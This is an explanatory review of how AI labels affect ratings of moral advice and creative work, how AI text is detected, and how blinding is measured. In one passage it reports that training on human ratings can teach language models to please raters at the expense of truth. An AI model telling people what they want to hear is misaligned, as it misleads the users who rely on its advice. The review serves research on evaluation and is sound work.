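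If readers were giving credit for human achievement, the second label should have carried a smaller penalty than the first. Readers may have assumed that the AI did nearly everything, or they may have reacted to the mention of AI without considering who did what. Wherever Raj and colleagues measured how authentic readers found a story, those ratings statistically accounted for the penalty. But a reader put off by the label might call the story inauthentic for that reason, so this doesn't show whether the dislike or the judgment of inauthenticity came first. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026) connects such penalties to the handmade effect, people's tendency to value a product more if they think someone made it with effort and care, even when a machine-made one is just as good.

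Labelling a work as AI-made may change people's behaviour less than their ratings. In an experiment reported by Abel, 654 people read part of a short story labelled as human or AI writing. They rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI writing, but they spent as long reading it and would pay or work just as much to finish it. That held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

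People still form a view of a work's maker when the label is removed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people saw 50 unlabelled pictures, guessed which ones humans had made and then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else and how often they guessed "human" overall. The figure was almost the same for AI pictures as for human ones. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a human had made it.

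Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which 230 people rated the quality of each poem before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Each extra point on the seven-point scale made readers 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human", although the AI poems had higher ratings overall. Readers rated poems they believed were human-written above those they believed were AI-written, and the gap was about as large as the effect of telling other readers who the author was. That comparison is rough because the human label also named a well-known poet.

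These results could mean that people enjoy a work more when they suspect a human made it, or that they treat their own enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. Having readers rate the poems first doesn't show which is true, since they may have been guessing silently as they read. If suspecting a human maker does increase enjoyment, an unlabelled rating still contains some of the bias that hiding the label was meant to remove.

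### What carries over to arguments

A proof copied from someone else's notebook proves its theorem as well as the original did. An examiner still has reason to care who wrote it, because the examiner wants to know whether the student can do mathematics. Dutton's point about achievement applies to the mathematician, not to whether the proof works. Walton's point applies better to proofs, since a reader has to know whether a text is meant as a proof, a sketch or a parody before judging it.

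The reasons for a moral verdict, such as that it was wrong to break a promise, are like a proof in that their soundness doesn't depend on who writes them down. But giving a moral verdict is also something a person does to or for someone else, and some of what people want from it depends on who gives it.

Who made a work can be part of its value when sincerity matters. Suppose a woman tells her brother that he was wrong to sell their mother's house without asking. He may care as much about whether she means it as about whether she is right, because he also learns from her words that he has hurt her. He couldn't learn that from the same sentence written by a hired letter-writer, even though it would be equally true.

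Experience is harder to classify. Suppose a nurse who has sat with many dying patients tells a family that it isn't wrong to stop treatment. Her words carry weight partly as evidence, since she may know things about such deaths that the family doesn't. If the family fully understood her reasons, they wouldn't need that evidence. But they might still want to hear the verdict from someone who has faced the decision herself, which a list of reasons couldn't replace.

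A verdict can also need someone to take responsibility for it. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (2005), Irvin argued that artists bear ultimate responsibility for the aims they pursue in their work, whereas the activity of forgery largely fixes the forger's aims. By analogy, a judge takes responsibility for a ruling by signing it. She has to give reasons, a higher court can overrule her, and the losing side knows who is responsible. An anonymous note with the same reasoning might be just as correct, but it wouldn't settle the case.

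None of these three things makes a verdict more likely to be true, except where experience serves as evidence. A blind reader can still assess whether the brother acted wrongly and whether the reasons given are good, but not whether his sister was sincere. People who mark down moral advice because of its source could be responding to the quality of the advice or to the sincerity of the adviser, and a single rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

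One way to decide whether blinding suits a judgment is to imagine an exact duplicate with a different history. A duplicate wine tastes the same and a duplicate argument is just as valid, so hiding the maker removes an influence that should not affect the verdict, though it may also remove some useful evidence. But a duplicate of the first Cubist painting, made last week, is not a breakthrough, and the same apology from a stranger is not an apology. Whether something is a breakthrough or an apology depends on its origin, so a judge who has to decide that cannot do it blind.

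Many judgments fall between these, and for them it helps to separate who made the work from how it was made. An orchestra's committee doesn't know who is behind the screen, but it knows that someone is playing live. Smith needed to know that the tape had been sped up, but didn't need the pianist's name. An organiser can often hide the maker's identity and still disclose the process. This is difficult with AI, because the label "AI-generated" reveals both.

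## How do people rate moral verdicts with and without an AI label?

Several experiments have compared an AI's moral verdicts with human ones without labeling which were the AI's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used ten short scenarios, such as a man robbing a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs, or someone wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, answered the same question. A representative sample of US adults then compared the two answers to each scenario, without knowing that a computer had written one of them. The abstract gives the sample as 299, but the analysis covers 286.

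Across ten pairs of answers, people agreed with GPT-4's answer about two more times on average than with the student's, and called it the more intelligent one about three more times. They also rated its author as fairer, more rational, more trustworthy and more virtuous. Their ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. The preference for GPT-4 was stronger for offences such as robbery than for breaches of convention such as the T-shirt.

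The comparison favoured the students in one way, because the researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but kept GPT-4's first attempt each time. But GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer, and few people would take a serious moral problem to a first-year student. In the paper's example pair, both answers say the robbery was wrong, so people were choosing between two explanations of the same verdict.

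Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to pick it out. Participants were right about 71% of the time. Accounts of the study often cite a figure of 80%, which is the share of participants who were right about more than half the pairs. Either figure is a problem for blinding, although only seven participants had guessed that an AI was involved before the researchers told them.

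### GPT-4 against The Ethicist

Comparing AI with professional advisers is a harder test. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* describes a 2023 experiment in which 404 people read questions from ten advice columns, each with the columnist's answer and one from GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answers about 70% to 85% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. In one, a man had hidden a trust fund from his spouse for years. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies and told it to write in the same style and at a similar length. Its answers averaged 323 words, and Appiah's averaged 343. The column published all twenty dilemmas after GPT-4's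 release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training.

Some participants rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the two sources scored about the same. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. The panels' choices differed somewhat:

| Panel | Choices favouring GPT-4 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% | Yes |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% | No |
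| MBA students | 51.3% | No |
| All together | 57% | Yes |

The expert panel is the most interesting of the three groups but also the least informative, because it had only eleven members. They made 110 choices, and the confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so they may have had no preference or may have preferred GPT-4 more strongly than the online participants did. The blinding was also imperfect. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) wrote in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, an earlier report on the same data, that comments from the students and experts suggested most had worked out the design by the time they finished, although participants still said they couldn't tell which advice was which.

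Another research team used the same column, and people often confuse the two studies. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, tested a later model, GPT-4o, on 50 of the column's dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice, and GPT-4o scored slightly above Appiah on almost every measure. Meincke and colleagues object that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. In the paper's first experiment, 501 US adults rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5-turbo and from members of the public, and the model again came out slightly ahead.

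### What happens when people see the label?

The main Wharton experiment tested the label's effect directly, with 642 new participants from an online platform. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources shown and picked GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without the sources and picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

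The gap of about 7 percentage points between the last two groups is the label effect, because only the label differed. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues think people became more favorable toward the AI once they saw how good its advice was, but they acknowledge that the question also changed, from whom people would rather ask to which text was more useful.

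Participants also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7. The averages in this table come from the study's statistical model.

| Advice | Source hidden | Source shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |
| Appiah | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |

Showing the sources seems to have raised Appiah's ratings more than it lowered GPT-4's, and GPT-4's small drop could be chance. *Nobel and novice* found a similar pattern, in which showing Vernon Smith's name helped more than showing Sabiou Inoua's hurt.

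*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found the same thing more clearly when people judged arguments that might contain fallacies. Compared with no label, a human label raised trust by 0.86 points and overall evaluation by 0.80. An AI label made no significant difference to either. A label for a human with AI help raised trust by 0.56 points, but a label for an AI with human help did not raise it significantly.

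One explanation is that people give credit to human authors and have nothing in particular against AI. Another is that by 2026 many readers half expected an unlabelled text to come from an AI, so the AI label gave them little new information. The difference matters for blinding because, if the second explanation is right, readers who see no label will already be marking the text down a little.

*Me vs. the machine?* found that people rated the same advice as less effective, less authentic and lower in quality when they knew ChatGPT had written it than when they believed another online worker had. They were also less inclined to recommend following it. But the experiment had no unlabelled group, so the difference could reflect a bonus for humans, a penalty for AI, or both.

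### Trusting an adviser, liking the advice and changing one's mind

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of trust in human and AI advisers on moral dilemmas, with more than 2,600 participants. People trusted the AI less, even when it gave the same advice. They also trusted advisers less for giving utilitarian advice, which is based on an act's overall consequences and may recommend harming one person to save several. Medical Economics points out that this was true of human advisers too, so the distrust isn't purely a reaction to machines. But people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, which may be one reason they trusted the AI less.

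Digital Journal reports that participants who agreed with the AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in the future. Trust in an adviser is partly a prediction about future advice, so it can stay low even when the current advice seems good. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, reports the same attitude among people whose own view matched a robot adviser's. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

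In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used a single experiment to measure people's trust in the adviser, their opinion of the advice and its effect on their judgments. They gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from "Frederick Shields", a man with a PhD in philosophy. For each dilemma, the advice recommended either the selfish option or the generous one.

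People rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 on a 100-point scale), but they rated the quality of the advice about the same under either name. Their own judgments also shifted in the direction of the advice, with a gap of about 13 points between the selfish and generous versions. The name did not significantly affect this gap.

Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The margin of error on the comparison was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself, so the human name could have made the advice much more or much less persuasive without the experiment detecting it.

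A larger experiment on political persuasion had a similar result. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The shift did not differ significantly between people told the author was an expert AI model, people told it was a human policy expert, and people told nothing about the author. Readers may care less about who writes a policy argument than about who judges somebody's conduct.

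How much advice changes a person's mind also depends on what they thought before. Someone who already agrees with the advice can rate it highly and change nothing, while an undecided reader may be moved by advice they consider mediocre. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated the quality of the generous advice at 78.9 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39.2. Yet in their second experiment, selfish advice changed people's answers more. Most people probably leaned towards generosity already, so the generous advice had less room to move them.

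It can be reasonable to be persuaded by an adviser you distrust. If the argument screens off its author, as Yudkowsky put it, a reader who finds the reasons good doesn't need to trust whoever gave them. But the third experiment by Landes and colleagues casts doubt on whether people were persuaded because they found the reasons good. They told 663 people that a chatbot called AdviceAI recommended the selfish option, and gave good reasons, absurd reasons or none. One absurd reason for selling the laptop online was that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

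The absurd reasons backfired and made people's answers about 7 points more generous. But good reasons were no more persuasive than a recommendation with no reasons. Landes and colleagues infer that people check advice for obvious faults and otherwise defer to it. They add that Krügel and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

Another possible reading is that readers supplied the argument themselves. The version without reasons reminded them that the laptop would fetch $300 online and only $200 from the uncle, which is the main reason for selling it online. Advice on a less obvious case, where the reasons would be new to most people, would better test whether reasons persuade.

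### Separating the writer from the label

In most of these experiments, an AI wrote all the labelled text, or the label was always true. To separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label, researchers need to show both AI and human texts under each label. Two papers on financial advice, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) and *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), describe this kind of design. People saw advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with a correct label, a wrong one or none.

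People rated the quality of AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it had an expert label than when it had no label. They also found expert-style advice more readable and less misleading than AI-style advice when both had an AI label. So a person who dislikes advice with an AI label may be reacting to both the label and the writing.

False labels work only if readers believe them, so in an experiment on relationship advice, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) used the 50 GPT-4 texts and 50 human texts that earlier readers had judged most likely to be written by a person. The GPT-4 texts still seemed slightly less human, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.87 for the human texts.

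The nearest equivalent for moral verdicts compares who wrote a justification with who readers thought wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 153 people short justifications for decisions in 60 scenarios. The justifications were written by humans or by two early models from the GPT-3.5 family. Some scenarios had no moral content, and others were dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Readers guessed who had written each justification and said whether they agreed with it.

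For dilemmas like the footbridge, readers agreed more with the models than with the human writers, though the difference was significant only for the newer model. But across all types of scenario, they agreed less with justifications they *believed* an AI had written. So they tended to think humans had written some of the AI's more popular answers.

Nobody assigned readers' beliefs about authorship at random, so readers may have guessed that a machine wrote whatever they disliked, as may also have happened with the poems that Chen and colleagues tested. The same problem affects *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, in which licensed psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice. They preferred the AI's advice overall, but 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written.

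The models in all the moral studies are now out of date. The Wharton team, Landes and colleagues, and Garcia and colleagues all published in 2026, but they used models released between 2022 and 2024. The Wharton researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that they would be curious whether the results would change now. Newer models write better, so they might do better in blind comparisons. The label effect could grow or shrink, because it depends on what people think of AI as well as on how well it writes.

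### Why might readers prefer the AI's answer?

GPT-4's success in blind comparisons could come from better moral reasoning or from something else readers like. Length is the simplest alternative explanation. About 70% of participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues said the human and computer answers differed in length, and the same share mentioned word choice. When the Wharton researchers matched the length and imitated Appiah's style, online participants still preferred GPT-4, but by a smaller margin than readers of the ten advice columns did. The studies used different columnists and questions, so the smaller margin is only weak evidence that length and style matter.

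Garcia and colleagues found that length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected whether readers guessed that a human had written a justification, but mostly not whether they agreed with it. When a model shortened the AI's answers and added typing errors, readers recognised them as AI-written less often and no longer preferred them in dilemmas like the footbridge. These results seem to conflict, although the rewriting could have changed more than length and spelling.

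Fluent writing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the models' higher ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni's study, attributes the models' apparent superiority to their style. Meincke and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. Copying Appiah's style made the texts more alike in style, but readers could still prefer a clear argument in his style to a muddled one.

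A chatbot's tone can also affect how people judge its character. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious cases, they attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot, especially when it recommended a difficult trade-off.

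The remaining possibility is that people like advice they already agree with. The best evidence is the gap of about 40 points between ratings of generous and selfish advice, because GPT-4o wrote both kinds at the same length. That gap is many times larger than any label effect in these studies. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports a similar pattern outside ethics. People found a nurse's advice more credible than an AI's, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than who gave it.

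Language models may be especially good at agreeing with people. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that this can teach a model to please its raters at the expense of truth. An answer close to the average opinion will also offend few readers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah told the Wharton team that he attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average".

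Agreement could also explain the preference for AI in the footbridge dilemmas. The newer model in that experiment was less likely than the human writers to endorse sacrificing one person for others, and readers tended to reject justifications based on saving lives. They may have preferred the model's answers because they agreed with its verdicts, whatever they thought of its reasoning.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having a human and an AI each argue for every verdict at the same length. An editor would then rewrite all the arguments in one plain style. If readers still preferred the AI's arguments, including those for verdicts they rejected, the most likely explanation would be that the AI gave better reasons.

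### Preference and correctness

If 60% of readers think a certain lie was justified, and readers simply choose the advice that matches their own opinion, the advice defending the lie will win 60% of blind comparisons, whether or not the lie was justified. A preference of about that size for GPT-4's advice shows that it appeals to readers, but can't show that it is morally correct. Terwiesch and Meincke measured perceived usefulness because most ethical dilemmas have no single best answer to check against.

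The experts' ratings are somewhat better evidence, because people who study ethics should notice bad arguments more often than the public does. But experts may also give fluent writing higher ratings, and philosophers disagree about many of these moral questions.

Researchers can still catch some mistakes without knowing the right answer by looking for contradictions. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on the same moral issue, and that people's judgments followed it anyway. GPT-4o's advice in the laptop dilemma also moved people in whichever direction the researchers had told it to argue. At most one of two opposite verdicts can be right, so an argument's persuasiveness is poor evidence that its verdict is correct.

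*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes tests of several models that favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas. The models also said "no" more often than "yes", even when the question was reworded without changing its logic. Someone rating one answer at a time would not notice this, because each answer may look sensible alone. A blind evaluation could reveal contradictions by showing judges a model's answers to both wordings together, but a model that favoured inaction under every wording would still pass.

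## Can readers or software tell that an AI wrote a text?

Leaving out the label "AI-generated" hides a text's source only if readers can't recognise the source from the writing. Orchestras avoid much of this problem in blind auditions by having every candidate play the same short excerpts. But two writers answering the same moral question will choose different words, lengths and orders of points, and any of these choices can hint at the source.

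Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked five heavy users of language models to explain how they told AI-written articles from human ones. Just over half of the explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as frequent use of "crucial" and "testament". About a third mentioned sentence structure, including frequent lists of three examples. One reader noticed the choice of names; 63% of the articles by GPT-4o included someone called Emily or Sarah.

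### How well do people do?

Most readers do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether an AI had written short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People also rely on poor clues. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), many assume that personal pronouns indicate a human author.

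Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine writing. The sample was less informative than its size suggests, because machines had written about 98% of the items. If the judgments were split the same way, fewer than fifty concerned human writing. The AI models were also old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

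Russell and her colleagues found that people who used language models heavily for writing were much better than others at recognizing AI articles. They gave people 60 articles, half by professional journalists and half by GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. The five heavy users flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across five such sets of articles, some of which the researchers had altered to make detection harder, the heavy users' majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

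Five readers are a small sample, and their results varied. One caught nearly every article by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, because its informal phrases seemed human. The readers also knew they were looking for AI writing. Someone judging the quality of an argument may notice less, and hardly anyone in Aharoni's moral Turing test suspected an AI without being told.

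Language models have improved since that experiment, but readers have also seen much more of their writing, so today's detection rates could be higher or lower. The difference between readers matters more for blinding, because an organiser who recruits academics or editors to judge moral arguments may well be recruiting heavy users of these models, who can usually recognise AI writing without a label.

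### How software detects AI writing

Most automated detectors are classifiers. Developers train a neural network on many texts labeled as human-written or AI-written, and the network learns which combinations of features distinguish the two. It then scores a new text, and the detector flags it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold.

Some detectors also use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gave the words in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ as it read, then

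perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. AI writing tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, and to vary less from sentence to sentence, because models usually pick words with a high probability. Plain, conventional human prose can also score low, so a detector that relies on perplexity can mistake it for AI writing.

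A detector can wrongly flag a human text (a false positive) or miss an AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, stress that raising the threshold for flagging a text reduces false positives but causes detectors to miss more AI writing. They tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI ones. The three commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most about 2% of the human passages in any genre, while an older open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78%. These figures show the detectors at their best, because Jabarian and Imas set each threshold using the same passages they tested. The commercial detectors generally made more mistakes on reviews of about 80 words than on longer texts. This matters for moral verdicts, many of which are only a few sentences long.

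The research group Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Some of the AI passages came from a simple prompt, and others imitated a particular author's style.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

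There were 495 human passages, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the AI passages.

General-purpose language models can now detect AI-written text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. The detector Pangram also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. On news articles published after the models' release, Carbon flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

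Small differences in the false-positive rate matter when most writers are human. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written and a detector catches 97% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it will flag about 49 AI texts and 10 human ones, so about one accusation in six will be false. With a rate of 0.01%, it will probably flag no human texts.

Language models can also identify which company's model wrote a text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. When a language model is the judge, as in the self-preference experiments described earlier, removing the label therefore hides little that the model couldn't work out from the text. The model may not use this knowledge, however, when it isn't asked about the author.

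Watermarks work differently, because the developer puts the signal there on purpose. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary the model should slightly favour for the next word. Readers see nothing unusual. Someone with the key counts the favoured words, G, in a text of T words and calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

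A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, so z should be near zero. If 140 of 200 words are favoured, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. If 14 of 20 are favoured, z is only 1.8, so short texts are again harder to identify.

A watermark needs the cooperation of the model's developer, as Russell and colleagues point out, and thorough rewriting can remove it. But it suits blind evaluation because the organiser can use it to check where a text came from, while the judges, who don't have the key, learn nothing from it.

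### Measuring whether the blinding held

Clinical researchers often ask patients at the end of a trial which treatment they think they received. In 2004 the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index that turns the answers into a score. If nobody can answer "don't know", the index for each group is

blinding index = 2p − 1

where p is the share of correct guesses. If everyone is right, it is 1. If half are right, as random guessing would produce, it is 0, and if everyone is wrong it is −1. With 80% correct, it is 0.6. In Aharoni's moral Turing test, where about 71% of the guesses were correct, it is 0.42.

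Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain that when people can answer "don't know", a blinding index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. They apply it to a trial in which cardiologists reviewed heart measurements made by either an AI or a human sonographer. Of the 1,740 guesses about the AI's measurements, 557 were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know", which gives an index of (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07. The index for the sonographers' measurements was 0.09. As a rule of thumb, researchers often treat an index below 0.2 or 0.3 as successful blinding.

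Interpreting the result requires both groups' scores. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had a sham treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone had made the same guess. A blind test of writing could give the same pattern if many readers now expect any unsigned text to come from an AI, as suggested earlier.

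Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, criticise the older indices and propose a simpler one. For AI writing, it would be the share of AI texts that readers think are AI-written minus the share of human texts they think are AI-written. For the readers in Russell's first experiment, the indices come out as follows:

| Readers | Bang's index, AI articles | Bang's index, human articles | Petroff's index |
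|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never use AI for writing | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Heavy users | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Petroff's index also gives a rough idea of how much of the label effect survives blinding. If suspecting an AI author lowers a rating as much as an AI label does, then

remaining bias against AI = label effect × Petroff's index

Suppose the label effect is 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Blinding would leave a bias of 0.02 points among the occasional users and about 0.36 among the heavy users, which is almost the full label effect. In practice a suspicion probably has less effect than a label, because readers hold it less firmly.

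### Guessing the source from the quality

The index can be high even when blinding worked. In a drug trial, patients who recover may guess that they got the real drug, and if the drug works they will usually be right, even though nothing about the pills revealed which was which. Judges of writing can likewise decide which text is better and then guess from that who wrote it.

Suppose an AI's answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the readers can't detect any difference in style. If they believe that AI writes better than people do, they will guess that the better answer is the AI's and be right 70% of the time, for an index of 0.4. If they believe the opposite, they will be right 30% of the time, for an index of −0.4. The two cases differ only in the readers' opinion of AI.

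In a study of poetry cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, readers were right about authorship only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. They may have assumed that the better poems were human. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that people identified 58.6% of false AI-written news items as AI but only 44.6% of true ones. Readers may have treated signs of falsehood as signs of AI authorship, although the false items could also have differed in style.

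A drug trial can reduce this problem by asking patients for their guess early, before the drug has had time to work. Asking early doesn't help much with texts, because readers encounter style and quality in the same sentences. A better test would use pairs of texts that a separate panel had rated equally good. If judges could still pick out the AI's text, they would probably be recognising its style. However, the panel members' own suspicions about who wrote each text could have affected their ratings.

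### Unmasking human authors

Scholars identified authors by their style long before language models existed. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, relies largely on habits that writers hardly notice, such as how often they use "of" or "but". In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel credited to an unknown writer, Robert Galbraith. The newspaper consulted Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, who compared the book with one of Rowling's novels and with novels by three other British crime writers. He measured word lengths, the 100 most common words, pairs of adjacent words and short runs of letters. Rowling was the closest or second-closest match on every measure, and no other writer consistently ranked that high. When the newspaper asked Rowling, she admitted that she had written the book.

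Juola's analysis showed only that Rowling was the closest match among the four authors compared. If a fifth person had written the book, one of the four would still have been closest. The tip made her a serious candidate, and her admission confirmed that she wrote the book.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, August 2026) has the same limitation. Gloire and Mitra gave models the title and abstract of a recent paper and five possible authors, four of them working on similar topics. The best model picked the right author 42% of the time, while twenty graduate researchers managed 11%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the researchers did worse than chance. The researchers also put the right author among their top four only 61% of the time, when chance would give 80%. Perhaps the other candidates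 seemed like more obvious choices, or perhaps there was a problem with how the study ranked the researchers' answers. Either way, the fourfold gap between the model and the researchers exaggerates the model's advantage.

Desai and colleagues set a harder task, with no list of candidates and no internet access. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020 and could use its 15,136 reviews, which had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. When it could choose from the conference's public list of reviewers, it correctly named the reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. It also correctly named at least one author for 46% of recent papers on language processing.

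The model could do this mainly for people whose writing was probably in its training data. It never identified reviewers it described as unfamiliar, but it named the writer of 76% of reviews by those it rated most familiar. Gloire and Mitra, by contrast, found little difference between senior and junior authors, probably because their model was given a list of candidates and didn't have to recall junior authors' names. A reviewer who asks a model who wrote a paper, without giving it a list of candidates, is therefore most likely to identify prominent authors, whom referees at the *American Economic Review* had also recognised most often.

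Much of the evidence about who wrote a text is in its ideas. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers working on the problem. One of them was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model had the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. The last task is slightly different, but an abstract clearly reveals a good deal about who wrote it, even though it is short and leaves little room for personal style.

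### Making both texts look alike

The mildest remedy is a common format. An organiser can set one length for all answers, remove headings and lists, and standardise spelling and punctuation. This takes little work and removes the most obvious clues, but a strict word limit favours verdicts that need few qualifications. Reformatting also leaves vocabulary and sentence structure unchanged.

A stronger remedy is to have someone rewrite both texts in the same plain style. Rewriting only the AI's text is less useful. When Russell and colleagues had a model paraphrase GPT-4o's articles, the heavy users' majority vote was still right every time. They cited typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% before paraphrasing. If a model rewrites the human text as well, both texts will contain such words, which will then no longer distinguish them.

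A text's ideas may still reveal that an AI wrote it, even when its wording does not. For *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduced about a million web documents to outlines of their content and had a model paraphrase the outlines. Almost none of the resulting wording looked human to Pangram, a detector that responds to wording, but a classifier trained on these outlines could still tell the sources apart. In later tests, it caught 91% of AI documents from their outlines, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Of 50 stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's plot, the classifier flagged 68% and Pangram flagged 8%. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, AI ideas more often had details that would fit almost any subject, claims that went beyond the evidence, and no mention of drawbacks.

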